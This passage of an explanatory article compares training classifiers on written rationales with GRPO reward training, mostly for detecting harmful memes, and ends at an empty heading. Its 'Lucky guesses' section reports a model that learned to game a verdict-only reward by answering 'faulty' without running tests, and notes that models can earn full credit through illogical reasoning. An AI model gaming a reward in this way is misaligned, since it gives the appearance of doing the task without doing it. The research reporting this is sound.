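# Training a classifier on written explanations or on rewards: which makes its reasoning carry over to new data?

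## What are the two ways of training, and what counts as transfer?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a few categories, such as harmful or harmless for a meme, or true or false for a claim. Developers now build many classifiers on language models, which can write an explanation as well as a verdict. The two main ways to teach a model to do this are to train it to reproduce finished explanations, or to let it write its own and reward it when the answer is good. New memes and claims keep arriving after training ends, so anyone who deploys such a classifier wants to know which method produces reasoning that still works on data unlike the training data.

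Much of the direct evidence comes from research on harmful memes. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the harm comes only from combining the picture and the caption. A photo of a printer with two 100-dollar bills coming out of it is captioned "look like a million bucks". The caption is a compliment and the picture is merely odd, but together they make light of counterfeiting.

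The label for this meme is just "harmful". A good explanation would add that the printer is producing banknotes, that the idiom about looking rich therefore suggests printing money, and that the meme presents a crime as a joke or a tip. The reference explanation for a related meme, a money printer captioned "make quick cash", is similar.

A bad explanation can look as good as a sound one. One model that Saha and colleagues trained to imitate explanations described the printer and quoted the caption correctly, but read the two together as a message of "financial empowerment" and gave the verdict "benign". The explanation's grammar and layout are fine. Its only fault is the inference that connects the picture to the words, and the verdict depends entirely on that inference.

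(Readers may find the harm in this meme slight. The label records what the makers of the dataset decided, and every accuracy figure in this field measures agreement with decisions of that sort.)

### Training on written explanations

Such an explanation is called a rationale. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes extractive rationales, which are fragments of the input, from abstractive rationales, which are new text. The meme studies use abstractive rationales. The survey traces the idea to 2007, when researchers used annotators' rationales mainly to make a text classifier more accurate rather than to explain it.

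Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given target text. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss adds up how badly it did on the correct ones:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, yₜ is the target's token at position t, and the sum runs over the whole target. Suppose a target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.02, and most of it comes from the token with the lowest probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss.

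In label-only SFT, the target is just the label. Saha and colleagues use a single token, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. In rationale SFT, the target is a rationale and the label. The rationales in their dataset average about 115 words, so the label contributes only one or a few of the more than one hundred terms summed in the training loss.

Rationales are either gold, meaning that people wrote or corrected them, or silver, meaning that a model wrote them, usually after seeing the right label. Saha and colleagues made silver rationales for all 1,630 of their memes. Three models each wrote an argument for the known label, a filter discarded any text that ended in the wrong verdict, and a fourth model merged the rest. Two annotators then reviewed and edited 330 of the merged rationales, which became the gold set. Because the model usually has the label when it writes a silver rationale, the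 rationale may not resemble the reasoning a model would use to reach that label on its own.

Other studies get their explanations from different sources. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, use explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and that human annotators rated at about 4 out of 5. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, train one of their baselines on the model's own attempts, keeping as targets those that end in the right label. Because "trained on rationales" can mean any of these things, readers should check which one applies to each study before comparing results.

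The order of the rationale and the verdict also matters. In explain-then-classify, the model writes its rationale first. Since a language model produces each token from the ones before it, the verdict depends partly on the rationale. In classify-then-explain, the verdict comes first, so the rationale cannot affect it. Even when the rationale comes first, it doesn't necessarily drive the verdict, because the model also receives the meme as input and may have reached an answer before it starts explaining.

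### Rewarding the model's own answers

In reward training, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely, so no target text is needed. The meme studies repeatedly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematics problems.

1. Sample a group of answers to the same input. Each complete answer is a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Saha and colleagues used 8 per meme.
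2. Score each rollout. An outcome reward looks only at the verdict, for example +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. Update the model so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

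Take the printer meme and a group of four. Three rollouts conclude "harmful" and one concludes "benign", so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is 0.5, which leaves 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 4, or about 0.87. Dividing gives an advantage of about 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. The four add up to zero, as they always do. (Software that computes the standard deviation with 3 in place of 4 in the denominator gets 0.5 and −1.5. The pattern is the same.)

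Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) write this in closed form in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. With n⁺ right answers and n⁻ wrong ones, each right answer gets an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺) and each wrong one gets −√(n⁺/n⁻). These values depend only on the counts, so if one of the three "harmful" rollouts reached its verdict by a bad argument, or by none, it still gets 0.58. Wang and colleagues stress that this matters most when there are few possible answers. With two labels, a blind guess is right half the time.

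The advantage also applies to the whole rollout, so in the wrong answer above, the accurate sentence describing the printer receives the same −1.73 as the mistaken inference after it.

Two brakes keep the update small. The first is clipping. For each token, training compares the probability under the updated model with the probability when the rollout was sampled; call the ratio r. With advantage A, the quantity to maximise is

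min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds r within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, the value in the study by Saha and colleagues, a token in a right answer brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. A token in a wrong answer brings none once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. The other brake is a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it stood when reward training began. Not everyone keeps it: *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out.

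Now suppose all four rollouts are right. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that meme. The same happens when all the answers are wrong.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these silent groups. If the model is right with probability p and the group has G rollouts, the chance of silence is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that is 43 per cent for a meme the model gets right nine times in ten, and under 1 per cent for one it gets right half the time. On a large collection of mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the overall share at 44 per cent for groups of eight. Two variants of GRPO treat these groups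 differently. DAPO discards them and samples more. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight easy and hard inputs get but has no effect on silent groups.

With outcome rewards, the model learns mainly from inputs that it answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A reasoning reward also grades the explanation, so it can give different scores to four correct answers to the same input, because some may be explained better than others.

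### How studies keep score, and on what

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the other, so most of the meme studies report macro-F1. If a classifier judges eight harmless memes and two harmful ones, flags two as harmful and is right about one of them, its accuracy is 0.8. For the harmful class, precision (the share of flagged memes that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful memes that are flagged) are both 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is 0.5. For the harmless class, precision and recall are both 7/8, so F1 is 0.875. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, about 0.69.

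The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 can be much wider in practice. ArMeme, a dataset of Arabic memes, has four classes, and 746 of its 1,134 test memes belong to the largest. A classifier that always chose that class would have an accuracy of 66 per cent but a macro-F1 of about 0.20. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On ArMeme, Kmainasi and colleagues find that conventional classifiers do better than their reward-trained model on accuracy but worse on macro-F1.

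Studies often report macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. On a test set with two equally common classes, random guessing scores about 50, and giving every example the same label scores 33. A score in the thirties or forties on a new dataset therefore often means that the classifier is giving nearly every example the same label.

Seven meme datasets recur in this literature.

- **Facebook Hateful Memes**: Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, rebuilt 10,000 memes on licensed stock photos and included near-copies in which a changed picture or caption turns a hateful meme harmless.
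- **Harm-C**: Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *MOMENTA*, gathered 3,544 real memes about COVID-19, about a third of them harmful.
- **Harm-P**: Its 3,552 memes, from the same team, concern US politics, and nearly half are harmful.
- **MAMI**: This set of 10,000 memes from social media and meme sites tests for misogyny.
- **PrideMM**: It contains 5,063 memes on LGBTQ+ themes, with labels for hate, target and stance.
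- **ArMeme**: Its 5,725 Arabic memes carry the labels propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other.
- **MuPHI**: This is the source of the printer meme, with 659 harmful and 971 benign items that Saha and colleagues made from generated images and overlaid captions, so that any harm arises only from the combination.

The positive label means different things in these datasets. Kiela and colleagues count a meme as hateful if it attacks people over characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and they explicitly allow attacks on famous individuals on other grounds. Pramanick and colleagues count anything that could harm a person, an organisation, a community or society, including damage to a politician's reputation. They give the example of a meme that is somewhat harmful to Joe Biden during an election but arguably not hateful. A classifier that had learned the Hateful Memes rule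 perfectly would lose points on Harm-P for applying it. Some errors that look like failed reasoning on a new dataset therefore come from the change of definition, and a macro-F1 score doesn't separate the two.

Studies that use the same dataset can have different test sets. For Hateful Memes, Saha and colleagues test on 500 memes, Mei and colleagues on 1,000, and Kmainasi and colleagues on 2,000. Comparing results within a study is therefore much safer than comparing them between studies.

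### Three meanings of transfer

To say that a classifier's reasoning "transfers" can mean three different things, and a model can achieve one without the others.

*The verdicts stay accurate.* Researchers train a model on one dataset, test it on another, and compare that score with the in-domain score, which comes from held-out items in the first dataset. This is easy to measure because it needs only labels, but it reveals the least about reasoning. A model could call the printer meme harmful because it has linked pictures of cash with that label, and its answer would still count as correct.

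One kind of transfer is that the explanations stay good on the new dataset. To check this, a person or another model has to grade the rationales, preferably against gold references, which are scarce. Mei and colleagues use three meme datasets but grade explanations against human rationales only on Hateful Memes, because the other two have none.

*The explanations still determine the verdicts.* A rationale is called faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict. A model can reach the verdict "harmful" for an unrelated reason and then write an excellent account of the counterfeiting joke, and a grader reading the text would see nothing wrong. The natural test is to delete the rationale, or replace it with one that argues the other way, and see whether the verdict changes.

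Several existing measures come close to testing this. Saha and colleagues swap a meme's caption or picture for a harmless one and check whether the verdict flips, which tests whether the verdict depends on the meme. They also grade whether each rationale supports the verdict that follows it, and Mei and colleagues have people judge the same thing. A faithful rationale must pass that test, but a rationale written to fit a ready-made verdict would pass too. Kmainasi and colleagues report "faithfulness" scores for their training rationales, but they use the word to mean that the text sticks to what is visible in the meme, and they say the scores do not describe the model's internal reasoning.

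Most studies measure only whether verdicts stay accurate on new data, or do not test on new data at all. Saha and colleagues criticise earlier work on harmful memes for reporting only in-domain accuracy. Mei and colleagues test each model on the dataset that supplied its training examples. Kmainasi and colleagues use "generalisability" to mean that the same training recipe works on a second task in a second language. That is useful to know, but it is little evidence of whether a trained model can handle unfamiliar data. The MuPHI study tests verdicts across datasets, but it grades explanations only against MuPHI's own gold rationales and never alters a rationale to see whether the verdict changes with it.

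## Why might copying explanations and earning rewards teach different things?

Rationale SFT and reward training can start from the same model, the same memes and the same labels. If one of them then does better on new datasets, the cause must be the text it learns from or how it uses that text to update the model. Researchers have proposed several causes. Dilution, hindsight and the use of another writer's words would all put rationale SFT at a disadvantage. But rationale SFT can also teach ideas that a model would never write unprompted, and outcome rewards can reinforce lucky guesses. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, science questions and toy problems, so these causes are still hypotheses for meme classifiers, though experiments could test each one.

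### Dilution: the verdict is a tiny part of the loss

The average MuPHI rationale is about 150 tokens long. Standard SFT weights every token equally, so a one-token verdict at the end gets about 0.7 per cent of the total weight.

Suppose the model gives the right verdict a probability of 0.5. Raising this to 0.9 cuts the loss by 0.59. The loss falls by exactly as much if training raises the probability of some stock phrase, such as the opening "The meme depicts", from 0.5 to 0.9, and a rationale of that length has room for many of those. (A share of the terms isn't quite a share of the update. Tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little, so the verdict's real influence can be above or below 0.7 per cent.)

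Explain-then-classify makes this worse because, during SFT, the model predicts the verdict after seeing the reference rationale, which usually gives the answer away. For example, the rationale for the "make quick cash" meme concludes that "the meme is harmful due to its promotion of fraudulent activities", so the model can then predict the label without understanding the meme. The real decision comes earlier, at the first words that imply harm or innocence, but the loss gives those words no special weight.

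One possible remedy is to give the verdict more weight in the loss. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) does this for tasks where the label takes about 2 tokens and the explanation between 14.5 and 26, so labels already make up 7 to 12 per cent of the target, far more than in MuPHI. Its model also writes the label before the explanation, so the extra weight falls on a prediction made from the input alone. If the rationale came first, most of the extra weight would go to a token that can already be predicted from the rationale.

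Another remedy is a separate output for the verdict. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, add a small classification network that reads the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Training minimises

L = L(generation) + L(classification)

so the verdict has a term of its own however long the explanation is. The price is that the explanation can't influence this verdict, and the label that the model writes in its text may disagree with it. Dropping the generation term is no solution either. When Yoon and colleagues trained on classification alone, the model's ability to write had virtually vanished after the 11th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and by the 13th it was producing strings like "Pom Pom Pom Pom".

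GRPO with an outcome reward avoids this dilution because the verdict sets the advantage for the whole rollout. If dilution is the main problem with rationale SFT, models trained that way should do badly even on their own test set, do worse with longer rationales, and recover without reward training once the verdict has its own output.

### Hindsight: the writer already knew the answer

The models that wrote MuPHI's silver rationales had instructions to "reason strictly in favour of the provided label" and not to express doubt about it. A student that copies such text may learn how a justification sounds without learning how to reach a verdict on its own. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and use, since the student can't see the answer that the writer could.

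In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model write two sets of solutions to the same 935 mathematics problems, one without seeing the answer and one with the answer shown and a request to reach it. They discarded every solution with a wrong result and trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1 per cent and the other scored 78.9. On harder olympiad problems, the gap was 27.2 points. Every training solution in both sets had a correct result, so a filter on correctness would not have caught the difference.

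The instruction caused most of the penalty. When the prompt still showed the answer but asked for a derivation first, the penalty on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, and under two more neutral instructions it was 1.3 and 0.7. Of the solutions written towards a known answer, 47 per cent stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27 per cent of those written without seeing it. The student trained on the solutions written towards a known answer also tended to state its answer early on new problems, where no answer was provided.

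Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, an important exception for classifiers. A meme verdict is also a choice from a short list, so hindsight may do little harm here. But they explain the exception by saying that such tests require selecting an answer rather than deriving one, and MuPHI's memes are designed so that the label follows only from an inference. The mathematics penalty was zero on the easiest problems and around 20 points on the hardest, so if there is a penalty for memes, it is most likely to appear on those that need the longest inference.

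*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tests for hindsight by planting a wrong answer. Teachers that normally saw the correct answer reached the planted answer four to five times as often as teachers guided by a trained prompt. According to the paper, the problem should be worst when the answer is short and has no intermediate steps, as with a meme label. Leaks can also be explicit, as in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), where some training rationales referred to the "ground truth". The student trained on them corrected itself 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.28 for its teacher. After filtering, the student's rate was 0.15.

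An alternative is to hide the label from the model. Yoon and colleagues had a model attempt each case several times and kept the first well-formed explanation that ended in the right label. This method drops every case the model never gets right, and those may be the most useful for training. Developers often show the model the label to avoid losing these cases, so explanations for the hardest cases tend to be written with the answer already known.

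If hindsight matters, two students trained on the same labels should perform differently on new data when only one learned from rationales written without seeing the label, even if a grader rates both sets equally. MuPHI's results can't settle this, because its pipeline always provided the label when generating rationales. Saha and colleagues say that the model that produced the "financial empowerment" reading had learned a template for writing rationales, which is equally consistent with hindsight and dilution.

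### Another writer's words

A common argument is that reward training changes a model less than copying someone else's text does, because the model learns from its own answers. The smaller change would then damage less of what the model already knew.

The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Suppose the starting model, shown the printer meme, gives a probability of 0.4 to a correct explanation in its own words, 0.1 to a correct one in the reference's words, and 0.5 to wrong explanations. If reward training removes the wrong explanations and keeps the ratio between the two correct ones, their probabilities double to 0.8 and 0.2. The trained model's divergence from the starting model is then log 2, or 0.69. SFT on the reference puts all the probability on the reference's wording, which gives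 a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. Both models now always explain the meme correctly, but the SFT model has moved more than three times as far from the starting model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a general version of this in *RL's Razor*. With a right-or-wrong reward, and under some technical conditions, methods in the GRPO family converge to the fully correct model closest to the starting one. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the contrast as a difference in the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which forces the model to cover everything in the target text. Reward training with a penalty for drift minimises KL(model‖target), which involves only answers the model already gives. The target in this case is the best policy under the reward.

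Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on a new task and measured how much they forgot of unrelated ones. How far a model had diverged from its starting version, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting on a toy problem with handwritten digits and 71 per cent with language models. They also tested separately two features of reward training, learning from the model's own answers and penalising wrong ones. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, a reward-training method. A method that penalised wrong answers but used text from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When they used SFT to train the toy model on the correct labels closest to what it already tended to produce, it forgot even less than with reward training. On this account, imitation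 causes forgetting only when the examples are far from what the model would already produce.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how copying correct text can cause wrong answers, using a simple two-class classifier that can express each class with any of several words. A word's score is the score for its class plus an adjustment for style, and the highest-scoring word decides the verdict. Suppose the benign class scores 1.0 on some meme and the harmful class 0.8, so the verdict is benign. Suppose also that the teacher always uses the same word for harmful memes but varies its wording for benign ones. If SFT then adds 0.5 to the teacher's usual harmful word and at most 0.1 to any benign word, the harmful word scores 1.3 and the benign words at most 1.1. The verdict flips to harmful, although the teacher never gave a wrong label. Reward training gives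 the same reward for every word of the right class, so a model that starts with no preference among those words doesn't develop one.

The proof covers a linear model with one-word answers and idealised updates, and it requires a teacher whose habits are stronger for one class than the other. That last condition, at least, is realistic, since MuPHI's benign rationales are shorter than its harmful ones (109 words on average against 125) and use a less varied vocabulary.

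Several results count against the wider theory. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), SFT on text from a reward-trained model reduced forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across all runs was only 0.52. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted by almost the same amount, but one kept 83 per cent of its earlier performance and the other kept 95 per cent. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) reviews a rival explanation, in which SFT updates for successive tasks interfere with each other more than reward-training updates do.

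The most serious challenge concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated earlier comparisons with gentler settings for SFT. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the old tasks. In another comparison, SFT with gentler settings matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

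Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the text's source more cleanly. A small student model learned from a larger teacher's token probabilities on text written by either the teacher or the student. At the lower learning rate, average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, with little difference between the two sources of text.

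So the claim that a model forgets less when it learns from its own words looks weaker than it did in 2025. It may be partly right, since Shenfeld and colleagues also tried dozens of settings and still found a gap. Piskorz and colleagues did find that student models trained on their own text did better on harder versions of an arithmetic game, although the advantage did not reliably last through later reward training.

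That benefit is closer to the kind of transfer that matters for classifiers. But nearly all of this work measures whether a model keeps an old skill, not whether it can handle a new meme dataset. The two are plausibly linked, because a classifier has to rely on what the original model learned about pictures, idioms and people when it classifies unfamiliar memes. If so, SFT at a lower learning rate, or on the model's own correct explanations, should close much of the gap on new datasets.

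### What only imitation can supply

Reward training can reinforce only what the model writes. If one rollout in a thousand contains the necessary idea, a group of eight has a 0.8 per cent chance of including it. SFT changes the model most where the explanation it copies differs from what it would have written, because a token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss. This is a disadvantage if the model already knows enough, but it's what a developer needs if the model has never connected a coded phrase with the group it insults.

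In classification, a model can pick the right label without understanding the example. If it can't see the point of a meme, about half its rollouts still end in the right label, and training strengthens whatever irrelevant argument they contain. This doesn't happen with a mathematics problem the model can't solve, because every rollout fails and GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, offer evidence that methods learned from copied solutions can carry over to other tasks. They trained a model on solutions to mathematics problems and used another model to label the methods in them, finding 138, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods. On general reasoning tests outside mathematics, models trained on these larger sets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions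 with them. The best mixture took 70 per cent of its solutions from a reward-trained version of the same model and 30 per cent from a stronger, less similar model. With about nine times as many examples, the best mixture they tried was 90 to 10. A small share of solutions from the less similar model therefore helped, but a large share did not. All the solutions came from models that had to find the answer themselves, so the result is not evidence for training on rationales written by someone who already knew the answer.

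*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) shows the corresponding failure of reward training in a model that predicts prosecutors' decisions. The model almost never predicted certain kinds of decision not to prosecute, so a right-or-wrong reward had almost no correct predictions of this kind to reinforce, and adding more of those cases to the training data did not help.

This suggests that the better method depends on the starting model. Rewards should be enough if the model already produces the right argument occasionally, but a model that never does has to be trained on written explanations that contain it.

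### Lucky guesses

Suppose that, under an outcome reward, a model reasons soundly in 60 per cent of rollouts, always reaching the right label, and guesses between two labels in the other 40 per cent. Half the guesses are right, so 80 per cent of all rollouts earn the reward, and a quarter of the rollouts that training reinforces are guesses.

If the answer is instead an open-ended number that a guess gets right one time in a thousand, correct guesses make up 0.04 per cent of all rollouts and fewer than one in a thousand rewarded rollouts. GRPO's early successes were on problems of this sort, where a right answer is good evidence of right reasoning. Multiple-choice questions fall in between. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, reports that a model can reach the correct letter through a completely illogical argument and still earn full credit.

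The outcome reward still favours sound reasoning over guessing. In a group of ten with the proportions above, eight rollouts are right and two are wrong, so each right one gets an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one −2. Sound reasoning always earns 0.5, while guessing earns 0.5 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of −0.75. The margin is 1.25, compared with about 2.04 when the answer is an open number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) sets up the problem the same way, scoring the reasoning and the answer separately while the reward depends only on the answer, and its optimistic conclusion is given in the title.

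Optimism about rewards depends on reasoning earning more than guessing. A shortcut that is usually right can earn more than an honest attempt that sometimes fails. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, saw this happen while training a model to judge whether computer programs were correct. The model could run tests before deciding, but 85 per cent of the training programs were faulty, so it could usually be right by answering "faulty" without testing. When the reward depended only on the verdict, it rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent, and the average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one. Deng and colleagues then changed the reward so that, when rejecting a program, the model earned most of the credit for producing an input that broke it.

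Saha and colleagues trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign MuPHI memes, so a model could not do well in training by always giving the same answer. On Harm-C, however, a model that always answers "harmless" is right about two times in three, both on the training memes and on test memes from the same source. On Harm-P, it would be right only about half the time.

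## When has training on explanations helped classifiers on new data?

Researchers have been adding explanations to classifiers' training data for almost two decades, and in some experiments the models did better on unfamiliar data. The benefit varies a lot with what the explanations contain and how training combines them with the labels. In one large experiment, adding labelled documents helped more than adding the same number of explanations.

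### Early work: from highlights to sentences

In 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko published a way to train a classifier on film reviews in which annotators had highlighted passages as evidence of the reviewer's opinion. They copied each review without its highlighted passages and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace re-ran this method in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016). It classified 88.9 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 86.4 and 86.9 per cent for two similar classifiers that used only labels.

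Zhang and colleagues also built the first neural text classifier to learn from highlights. It estimated how likely an annotator would be to highlight each sentence, then gave the likely sentences more weight when judging the whole document. The tests were all in-domain. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 87.1 to 90.4 per cent. On four medical datasets, where the task was to judge whether a clinical trial's design left room for bias, accuracy rose by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. A rival network that learned its sentence weights from labels alone did worse on all five datasets, so the highlights added useful information beyond the labels.

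Unlike highlights, which can only mark words in the input, written explanations can add information the input leaves out. In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset with about 550,000 training examples. A model is given two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify the pair as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction (the premise rules it out) or neutral (neither). In one example, the premise describes a couple playing in the tide with their young son, and the hypothesis is that the family is sitting down for dinner. The label is contradiction, and the explanation is that the family can't be doing both at once.

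Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) report in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* that Camburu and colleagues found it hard to generate explanations like the human-written ones on the original dataset, and harder on other datasets.

### Better verdicts on tasks outside the training data

The best evidence that rationales can improve verdicts on new data comes from Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They assembled 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task, including sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. Tencent's commercial model Hunyuan-turbo wrote 252,507 silver rationales for the training examples and was given the correct label each time.

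Shi and colleagues tested transfer by training on ten kinds of task and testing on an eleventh. They left out four tasks in turn, using Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. The table gives the average score on those four tasks, out of 100.

| Model size (parameters) | No extra training | Labels only | Labels and rationales | Gain from rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 8.1 |
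| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 1.1 |

Rationales improved all 12 results, by 0.5 to 14.2 points. The gains for the largest model are weak evidence, because each figure comes from a single training run and three of its four gains are below one point. Shi and colleagues stress that this model, when trained with rationales, beat an untrained model ten times its size on two of the tasks. On one of those tasks, though, it also beat the larger model when trained on labels alone.

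Most ways of adding the rationales made the models worse. Shi and colleagues compared four formats with label-only training, this time testing on the same kind of task as in training. These are averages over five tasks:

| Training target | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
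| Separate examples, pooled loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate examples, separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last format, which Shi and colleagues call Align, beat label-only training at every size. Each example appears twice in a training batch, once with the label as its target and once with the rationale. The loss is

L = (average loss over label tokens) + (average loss over rationale tokens)

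The label therefore gets half the weight, however short it is. When Shi and colleagues varied the split, equal weights usually worked best.

This is good evidence that dilution is a real problem. Ordinary rationale training hurt the models even on the kinds of task they had trained on, and giving the label its own loss reversed the damage. Longer rationales also seem to have hurt more. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 12.1 points from writing rationales after its labels on the task with the longest rationales, and at most 3.3 points on the other four. (The tasks differ in other ways too, so length may not be the whole reason.)

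Shi and colleagues tested only Align on left-out tasks, so their success doesn't show that ordinary rationale SFT, with one loss over the whole text, would have transferred.

### Does it matter what the explanations contain?

Align trains the model on each example twice. The extra practice might help regardless of what the second target contains, or producing a long text might make the model less likely to memorise its training data. Training the model on real explanations taken from other examples controls for both possibilities.

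Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) ran that control as part of a larger study, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters: a smaller and a larger version of each of T5, BART and GPT-2. The models learned to give either a label alone or a label followed by a human explanation. The training sets for language inference ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

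A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. In SNLI, for example, hypotheses that contain "sleeping", "nobody" or "cat" are unusually likely to be contradictions. Ross and colleagues picked out hard test examples, in which words like these point to the wrong label. They also used two outside datasets. CAD consists of examples that people edited to change the correct label. HANS tests whether a model relies on superficial features of sentence structure.

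The table gives results for BART-large with 1,000 training examples. The last two columns show the change from label-only training.

| Test set | Labels only | Matching explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Hard SNLI examples | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| CAD | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |

Explanations helped only when they matched their examples, so the gain doesn't come just from extra training or from generating text. HANS is the exception, but its two labels are equally common, so a model can score 50 by always giving the same one. The gains are also small. The 2.04 points on the hard set amount to about seven of its 333 examples. Results for three other models were broadly similar, though matching explanations made little difference for T5-large.

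The explanations also have to be about the right thing. ECQA adds explanations to a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question is where you would get a dog if you didn't have one, and the options are a pet store, outside, a neighbour's house, a park and a rug. The "positive" explanation is that pet stores sell animals. The "negative" one rules out the other options: dogs in parks and streets are strays, the neighbour's dog belongs to the neighbour, and a rug is a floor covering. A third kind combines the two.

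With 1,000 examples, BART-large scored 48.3 per cent after training on labels alone. Adding positive explanations raised the score by 2.2 points, while adding negative ones lowered it by 4.1 and using both kinds lowered it by 2.3. Ross and colleagues suggest that positive explanations help because they stay on the topic of the right answer. Negative explanations are mostly about the wrong options, so they may strengthen the model's association between the question and those options.

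Negative explanations may also do harm because they are longer, averaging 60 tokens to the positive ones' 29. Ross and colleagues tried to rule this out by cutting the longer kinds to at most 96 tokens, and the harm remained. This control is weak, because most negative explanations were probably already shorter than that. However, GPT-2-medium gained from all three kinds, and most from the combined one. Negative explanations were still the least useful kind in all four models that Ross and colleagues tested this way. By this standard, MuPHI's rationales are the helpful kind, because the models that wrote them had to argue for the right label.

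### When labelled examples are plentiful

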